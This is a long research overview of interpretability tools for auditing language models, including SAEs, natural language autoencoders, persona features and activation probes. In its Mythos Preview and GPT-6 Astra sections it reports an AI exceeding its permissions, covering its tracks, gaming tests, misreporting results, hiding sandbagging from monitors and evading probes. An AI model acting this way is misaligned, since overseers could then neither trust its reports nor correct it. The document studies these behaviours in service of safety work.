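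The researchers also tested emotion vectors, which they computed from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. They cut off real sessions just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue while they steered it. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect.

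The internal methods helped less when Anthropic tried to find out how training had produced these behaviours. A feature's effect often changed during post-training, so the researchers could not explain a change in behaviour by showing that a feature had grown stronger. In some cases, they found the cause by searching the training data for phrases or commands from transcripts of the bad behaviour. Ordinary text search had also done as well as the SAE in the earlier exercise with a planted flaw.

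### Turning an activation into sentences

An SAE can only identify features in its dictionary, which someone then has to interpret. An activation verbalizer instead writes a few short descriptions of a single activation's content. Anthropic used one on Mythos Preview but published the details a month later, in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training the verbalizer together with a second model that checks its descriptions.

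The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with one special token as a placeholder. The researchers replace that token's vector with the activation h, and the verbalizer generates a description z of h. The second model, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It takes only z as input and computes a vector ĥ. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which resembles an SAE with English text in place of the list of feature scores.

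Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between h and ĥ. To report the result, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), each has a squared error of 0.1, and the FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. Descriptions with no information would give an FVE of 0 at best.

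The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression, since its output is a vector that can be compared with the original activation. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning because its output is text. For open-weight models, the researchers had the verbalizer write several descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions led to reconstruction errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, training would make the first more likely and the third less likely.

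Starting from plain copies did not work, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a token and produced nonsense. The researchers first trained both models on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a text broke off, and they admit that this prompt "leads the witness". After this stage the FVE was 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions get their readable style largely from the summaries, so sounding like thoughts is not evidence that they are accurate.

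Better evidence comes from editing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, edited related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

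In a second test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a note in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common. This result is harder to dismiss as pushing the model towards a particular word, because the edit did not mention which number to write.

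### How a false description can pass the test

A good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activation, but the description can still be false. If the verbalizer wrote "dogs" whenever an activation represented cats, and the reconstructor learned to turn "dogs" back into the cats direction, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording. But this test would not catch the "dogs" code, because a French translation would still mention dogs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that pairs of verbalizers and reconstructors did develop private codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew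 the ground truth. The reconstructions depended on false statements, and two natural changes to the training did not fix this. The result shows that the training objective permits such codes, but not that Anthropic's NLAs have them.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related distinction between identifying an activation and describing it. It cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its title.

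The descriptions from Anthropic's NLAs can contain made-up details. In the rabbit example, the description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean royal history, a description named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims against the original texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem.

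These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. There is no similar record for checking claims about what the model was planning, and the rules of thumb may not apply to them. Anthropic therefore treats the descriptions mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

That worked well when researchers investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to a Russian speaker came before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched for such examples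 and found them.

NLAs did less well in a repeat of the exercise with the planted flaw, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to exploit the errors of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% without one. In the original exercise, the human team without access to the training data had failed to find it.

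The choice of layer also helped. The researchers put the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. The text from an NLA two-thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models, though it often described individual quirks. In a real audit, nobody knows the right layer in advance. Anthropic trained its SAE for Mythos Preview, and the NLAs for its main tests on Claude models, two-thirds of the way through.

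### Concealment in Mythos Preview

The two methods together were most informative when the model gave an innocent explanation for its actions. In one internal session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have, and it designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that the deletion was to keep later file comparisons clean. As the model ran the cleanup, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection".

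In another session, the model had been told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer was visible. The model then submitted the answer without disclosing its source and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. It had written out its reason for widening the margin, so the transcript alone was enough to establish the deception. The activations mainly helped to show that the broad search was accidental.

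A third case depends more on the verbalizer. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test and reported success. The model never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, including worries about a penalty for deleting tests. The SAE showed features for rule breaking but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned a grader feature, which is plausible given how many concepts SAEs miss. But according to the system prompt, most of the reward came from passing the tests, so the references to grading could simply reflect the prompt. The researchers did not test whether these representations affected the model's behavior.

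Anthropic saw the two cover-ups only in earlier versions of the model. Most of these internal analyses also used early versions, and they don't show how often the final model behaves this way.

### Evaluation awareness that the model did not state

Anthropic had inferred Sonnet 4.5's unstated awareness of tests by amplifying or suppressing parts of the model. The verbalizer let the researchers look for this awareness directly. In the automated audits of Mythos Preview, they first removed conversations that openly discussed evaluation. They then applied the verbalizer at the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming answer, and a grader checked whether the resulting description mentioned a test.

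The table compares the results with those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Anthropic's summary of their work report for Opus 4.6:

| Model and material | Unit | Signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, automated audits | turns | 7.6%, mostly unstated |
| Mythos Preview, internal programming sessions | turns | about 0.3% |
| Opus 4.6, test for destructive coding | transcripts | 16%, none stated |
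| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified (a programming benchmark) | problems | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, internal programming sessions | transcripts | 4% |
| Opus 4.6, ordinary claude.ai conversations | transcripts | under 1% |

A further 9.4% of the turns in the Mythos Preview audits were ambiguous. The problem looks larger when counted by conversation, since about 29% contained some unstated awareness.

The figures for the two models are not comparable. For Opus 4.6, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. This rule gives each transcript 50 chances of a false alarm, but the low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms were rare. The 4% for programming sessions was two transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

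Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measurement tracked the model's actual suspicions by changing things that should affect them. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests, such as turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone in a laboratory, lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on each of the 11 evaluations.

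This is good evidence for comparing one test with another, but it doesn't show how accurate the percentages are. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage where the model stated it. A simple probe for evaluation awareness on Mythos Preview was also noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The 26% on SWE-bench may partly reflect the model recognizing a famous benchmark rather than suspecting a trap, since some descriptions named the benchmark.

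Anthropic then repeated the suppression experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, with better controls than it had used for Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used pairs of prompts to compute directions for three concepts: being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. As controls, they used directions computed from pairs unrelated to these concepts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They scaled all the directions in the same way.

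Suppressing the three directions made Mythos Preview mention testing less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Awareness of tests therefore made Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it was, but does not seem to explain its advantage over earlier models. As with Sonnet 4.5, suppression may have made the model less wary of bad requests in general.

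### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 4.7 followed on April 16, nine days after the system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic again monitored training transcripts and repeated the suppression experiment. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, although fewer than 1% of transcripts in the basic audit mentioned evaluation. Anthropic wrote that the finding needed further work and had not fully resolved it before release.

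Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review the draft alignment assessment. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the review as listing the suppression result among the concerns that had received the most attention inside the company. Anthropic took the result seriously but did not delay the release over it.

In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said they planned to include NLA checks for unstated evaluation awareness in future audits before release. Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 all came later, but the plan does not show whether the checks took place or what they found. The computation required limits how thorough they could be. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. The reinforcement learning alone for Gemma 3 27B's NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

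In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a different way to put activations into words, the Jacobian lens. It is named after the Jacobian, a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. It identifies concepts that the model is ready to express, whether or not it does. The lens relies on these measured effects rather than on a second model that writes freely, so it is less prone to fabrication, but it doesn't produce explanations in sentences.

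The researchers call the set of these representations the J-space and compare it to the "global workspace", a theory in neuroscience about the small part of the brain's activity that is available for conscious report and reasoning. Once "France" is active in the J-space, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. If that holds generally, auditors could look for deliberate planning in the J-space first. The J-space would be less useful for finding behavior that doesn't depend on deliberate reasoning, such as the destructive actions that Mythos Preview took with little apparent reflection. The paper describes how Claude works in general and does not audit a particular release.

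### Effects on training and release decisions

The best evidence that these methods had a practical effect comes from training. Feature monitoring for Mythos Preview uncovered problems in training tasks, and Anthropic says it sometimes fixed them. Anthropic never used feature scores directly as a reward or penalty. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid the feature but keep the behaviour. The NLA for Opus 4.6 led researchers to the mistranslated training examples.

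Anthropic made its release decisions for other reasons. It withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because ordinary testing had shown that the model could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and uses internal analysis as supporting evidence. Anthropic argues that earlier models were unlikely to have been hiding dangerous goals, mainly because their long use had produced no warning signs, and adds that it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work.

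Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In September, with Fable 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk from very low to low. It attributed the change to incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, so the higher rating did not come from interpretability findings.

Outsiders can check the methods much more easily than the findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open-weight models, which a commenter in Hacker News' *Natural Language Autoencoders* discussion listed as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the recipe to another model, Qwen3-8B, with a stricter test than Anthropic's. The researchers look for facts such as an essay writer's native language,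 and ask the model for the same facts in 32 ways to make sure it can't simply state them. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model decoded activations from larger models better than verbalizers matched to those models did, which could eventually reduce the compute needed. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

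None of this lets anyone outside Anthropic repeat the audit of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic keeps the model's activations, the SAE, the verbalizer and the internal transcripts private. Anthropic did publish the full prompt for the experiment with odd and even numbers, but even that experiment appears not to work through the public API, where small differences in how the model runs are enough to change its answer.

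## OpenAI and other developers: diagnosing misaligned behaviour from internal features

OpenAI's best-known interpretability study examined misbehaviour that the researchers had caused deliberately, whereas the misbehaviour Anthropic investigated in Mythos Preview had arisen by accident and was often hard to trace to its origin in training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) followed up a discovery by Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

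### How bad advice spreads

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested it on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious or illegal suggestions. When they asked a copy trained on wrong car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for developers to filter out of training data.

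The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model produced its own answers, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. The model never saw an example of a bad answer, and a reward carries much less information than a written example, so it can't simply have copied a malicious style. Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something the model already represented. A version without safety training sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

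### Finding the persona features

To look for that representation, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the bad fine-tuning, as Anthropic later did for Sonnet 4.5, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered with each one and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, limiting the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

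They called the strongest feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the damaged copies. Many of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice.

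This suggests that training a model to give bad medical advice strengthens the villains among the many characters it learned to imitate from its original training text. That is an easy way to make such advice more likely, but it also makes other wrongdoing more likely, such as suggesting a bank robbery.

Turning up the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, even though most of the training data contained factual errors. A feature for satire did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any of the damaged models, so saying that the model became a villain is at best a rough summary of several changes. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that several features for helpful assistants were among those that weakened most, and that these assistant features had a causal link to good behaviour.

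Researchers at the University of Bonn have since found similar features in four open-weight models (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the personas come from the original training text.

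### Early warning and repair

The change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the aligned copies of GPT-4o from the misaligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had chosen the feature partly for its increased activation in some of the same misaligned models.

Mixing good and bad training data gave a more useful result. Misalignment appeared in the tests once 25% of the data was subtly wrong health advice, or once 75% was insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. But a model trained on 5% bad data may never misbehave, so the increase is better evidence of a problem with the data than of future misbehaviour. To use this signal, a developer would also need to know how much the feature's activity varies during ordinary fine-tuning.

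The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests. The feature had indicated a real problem that the main test missed.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. The researchers took a copy of the model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct code. Misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, an unrelated field, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The paper is inconsistent about the amount of data used, since 35 steps of four make 140 examples, but the figure is 120 in the text and 200 in a table. All three figures are less than 4% of the 6,000 insecure examples. On a broader set of tests,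 some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

This repair did not use the SAE. Any developer who noticed the problem could have tried more training on good examples, so the features mainly helped to explain and detect the damage. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily and had a copy of the model from just before it appeared. The study is a research prototype.

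### Tracing a bad answer within one model

Developers often have no copy of the model without the misaligned behaviour to compare with. Even when they do, the features that differ most between the two copies are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) avoided both problems by comparing good and bad answers from the same model to the same prompt.

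For each feature, they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the feature's direction in the prompt's activations went back to its average level:

δ_i = −(g·d_i) · ((x − x̄)·d_i)

Here x is the activation at a token of the prompt, x̄ is the average activation over many prompts, d_i is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is higher for less likely answers. As in Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, using the gradient avoids running a separate experiment for each feature.

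Suppose a feature is 2 above its average, and the slope g·d_i is −0.2 for the bad answer and +0.1 for the good one. Then δ is 0.4 for the bad answer and −0.2 for the good one, a difference of 0.6. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, removing the feature would make the bad answer about a third less likely. Another feature might be 9 above its average, with a slope of −0.01 for both answers. Its δ is 0.09 for both, so the difference is zero, and the feature does not favour the bad answer over the good one even though it is much more active.

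The researchers averaged these differences over tokens and answer pairs, then steered with the top 100 features to check the estimates. They used 35 pairs from a model trained on wrong health information and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, choosing features this way yielded more that could change the behaviour than choosing the 100 whose activity differed most between a misaligned and an aligned model.

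A feature that the researchers called "provocative" was most active on emotionally charged political argument. Steering an aligned model with it increased both misalignment (by 53%) and undesirable validation (by 40%) more than steering with any other feature they tested. The two faults may share a cause, but the steered answers were often aggressive, with violent or extreme rhetoric, and a grader might mark such answers as bad in either test. The result is better evidence that the feature can produce both faults than it is of how they normally arise.

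The method still needs examples of the fault, so it can't find one that nobody has noticed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report using it to decide whether to release a model.

### SAE features in OpenAI's monitoring research

OpenAI researchers have also tested SAE features as inputs to detectors. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that SAE-based probes did better than probes on raw activations when little compute was available at inference. This agrees with Goodfire's result for Rakuten but conflicts with the negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues and from Google DeepMind.

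A developer with more compute can describe the monitoring task in a prompt and train a probe on the activations that follow. The model then processes the text in the context of the question, but it must do this separately for each question, which uses much of the compute a probe would save. The simplest alternative is to ask the model and read its answer. Tillman and Mossing considered this a reasonable baseline, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

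### What OpenAI's live safeguards read

OpenAI also reads activations in live use, with what it calls activation classifiers, to guard against misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI first deployed them with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and continued to use them in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

In higher-risk uses, these classifiers monitor the model while it answers. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes it. If the check corrects a false alarm, the user has a short wait.

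Activation classifiers also help to screen all conversations. In the first stage, some of them check for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics, alongside an updated version of the topic classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. If any classifier flags a message, a language model trained to apply OpenAI's safety rules decides whether to block the response. If an activation classifier and a text classifier each missed 10% of relevant messages, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. Using both also produces more false alarms for the language model to check.

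This is a live deployment, since the system can pause or block what users receive. Its activation classifiers use the same basic idea as the probes for Gemini and Claude. OpenAI does not disclose the classifiers' design or say whether they use SAE features. It tested the misuse monitor as a whole, so the results do not show how much the classifiers contribute. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, has the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol, which should include activation classifiers.

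OpenAI uses a different system to watch for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deleting data without permission. This system reads the conversation, the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before and between actions). It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes. The system also depends on the model writing down enough of its reasoning.

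### When written reasoning reveals less

In 2025, OpenAI had introduced its persona study by calling chains of thought useful for understanding current models, while warning that "this may not remain true into the future". GPT-6 Astra gave that warning some substance. Its written reasoning is often shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and leaves out more of the evidence a monitor needs. It is also much better at controlling what it writes:

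| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about the style or content of its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from its reasoning, after it was told to hide them | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The UK AI Security Institute measured the maths result and noted that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. For the last row, OpenAI told the models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge.

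In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target. When OpenAI also mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote less reasoning, and some successful attacks contained none. A monitor that could also see the actions caught every attack. Seeing the actions helps less when a model deliberately underperforms, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of either model's deliberate wrong answers on the multiple-choice test.

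The evidence against Astra is limited. OpenAI told the model to misbehave in most of these tests, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When a secret maths task required written reasoning, a monitor with full access always detected it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. The system card names activation monitoring as one alternative under investigation. OpenAI also said it would not let monitoring deteriorate beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

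A detector that reads activations does not need the model to write anything, so it is a natural way to look for deliberate underperformance. Such a detector is harder to train than one for weapons questions, because the easiest examples to collect come from models told to underperform. The detector might learn to recognise the instruction rather than the underperformance, as with the bad sessions in tests of monitors like the one for Kimi K3. The persona study found its features without such instructions, but in models damaged by a narrow and obvious kind of training.

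Model architecture may make the problem more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing a word. OpenAI is quite confident that this did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed worried more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard. Developers can still read activations in a looped model, but they have to decide which of the repeated passes to monitor.

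### Alibaba's Qwen-Scope

The Chinese company Alibaba has trained SAEs for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and offers them in a toolkit called Qwen-Scope. Alibaba Cloud suggests using their features to steer answers, classify and generate data, and improve training. These are potential applications rather than reported uses, so Qwen-Scope counts as a research prototype. Its closest counterpart is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

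## Hallucinations: using internal detectors to train a model

OpenAI's activation classifiers can stop a harmful answer, but they don't make the model less likely to write another. A developer could instead use a detector's score in training, so that the model learns to avoid what the detector flags. In February 2026, Goodfire published an attempt to do this for hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact.

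Reinforcement learning works best when answers are easy to check. A computer can test a piece of code in seconds, but checking a biography takes a person or a model with web search, and training needs millions of checks. Goodfire planned to do the fact-checking once, train probes to predict the results, and use the probes' scores as rewards.

### How Goodfire built the reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 12B answer about 21,000 factual questions four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about 65 claims per answer, such as names, dates and citations, and checked each twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers treated the claim as undecided. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65% were supported and 23% were not.

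The researchers then asked Gemma to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim. Gemini judged 69% of the retractions successful, but only 15% of the corrections, which had to supply the right fact as well as withdraw the wrong one.

These labels were used to train four probes on Gemma's activations. One marks which tokens form a claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. The other two are reward probes, which estimate the probability that a correction or a retraction succeeds. The probe for unsupported claims had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out answers.

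During reinforcement learning, Gemma answered questions, the probes flagged doubtful claims, and Gemma wrote 32 possible responses to each flag. A frozen copy of the original Gemma then read each response, and the reward probes scored the copy's activations. If p is the estimated probability of success, the rewards were:

correction: p

retraction: 0.65 × (p − λ)

The researchers limited p and p − λ to between 0.1 and 0.95. A response scored 0 if it was vague or defended the claim, and −0.2 if it was unreadable. Training then increased the likelihood of responses that scored above the average for their claim.

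The number λ keeps the model from always retracting claims, which is easier than correcting them. It rises when retractions exceed 40% of responses and falls when they are rarer. With λ = 0.2, a retraction that is 90% likely to succeed gets a reward of 0.455, less than a correction that is 50% likely to succeed. After 60 steps, Gemma correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes had caught, but corrected less than 3%. By step 360, it corrected between 13% and 20%, depending on the training run.

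Goodfire estimates that using Gemini as the judge for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000 in search fees, 90 times the $3,818 cost of the probes. This estimate excludes the cost of grading the roughly 660,000 responses used to train the reward probes. At the same price per search, that would add about $23,000 and reduce the saving on a single training run to a factor of about 13, though further runs could reuse the labels.

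### What the 58% reduction includes

Goodfire's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new questions. The averages over three training runs show where it comes from:

| Setup | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, with responses inserted into the answer | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after adjusting for the effect of each response | 7.4 | 58% |

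In the last two rows, the probes check the answer as Gemma writes it. When they flag a claim, Gemma writes 32 responses to it, and the reward probes help select one to insert before the answer continues. This prevents Gemma from building on the error and seems to make it more careful afterwards. The last row excludes claims that Gemma successfully corrected or retracted and includes true ones that it wrongly changed.

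More than half of the improvement does not depend on reinforcement learning. With one response per flag instead of 32, the same setup reduced unsupported claims by about 31% for the original Gemma and about 57% for the trained one. Using the trained model without the probes would give only a 10% reduction.

Reinforcement learning added a benefit that the labelled examples alone did not provide. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Gemma on those examples, the reduction with inserted responses was 39%, and the model on its own did not improve. They evaluated only one such run.

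The training also led the model to change or withdraw about one true claim per answer. Between 12% and 15% of the flags were on true claims. The original Gemma defended the claim in roughly 29% to 44% of these cases, but the trained model almost never did, because defending a claim earned no reward. In about 3% of answers, the inserted responses disrupted the text. Asked about a real US Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote that it knew of no such case, then alternated between describing it and retracting the description.

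Other abilities seemed to change little. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by one percentage point or less, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. But some of these tests could easily have missed a loss. The original Gemma scored 23.3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH in Goodfire's setup, compared with a published score of 83.8%, so the setup probably marked many correct answers wrong. The evidence is better that the model did not become more accurate by saying less, since it made almost exactly as many claims per answer as before.

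### The objection to training against a detector

A model can get a better score from a probe by becoming more accurate, or by changing its activations so that the probe misses its false claims. The second can be easy if training rewards changes in the activations the probe reads. Suppose the probe flags a claim when the first number in the activation is above 1, and false claims have the activation (2, 0). Training could move them to (0, 2). The claims would still be false, and later layers could still use the information in the activations, but the developer could no longer use the probe to detect them.

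The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* makes the general objection that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, accepts in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that naive methods have this problem. His example is a model that learns mathematics from text written in pirate slang. If the developer simply removes the "pirate" direction from each training update, the model eventually learns another way to represent the slang.

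Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can affect its reward only through the text it writes, and changing its own activations doesn't raise the reward. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the probe, for instance by imitating the style of successful corrections, but Goodfire found no sign of this. As training went on, Gemini's checks using web search confirmed more of the corrections and found fewer unsupported claims, so the model's accuracy improved along with its reward. Goodfire had also used Gemini to label the training data, so any consistent error by Gemini could have affected both the reward and the test. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

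The reward probes also selected responses about as well using the trained model's activations as they did using the original's. In *Features as Rewards*, its blog post about the paper, Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't support such a broad claim, because using a frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations.

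The tests covered three runs of 360 steps each, on one 12-billion-parameter model and one task. Each step used 32,768 responses of about 180 tokens, so a run covered about 12 million responses and 2 billion tokens. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. This is a substantial test, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might lead the model to evade the probe.

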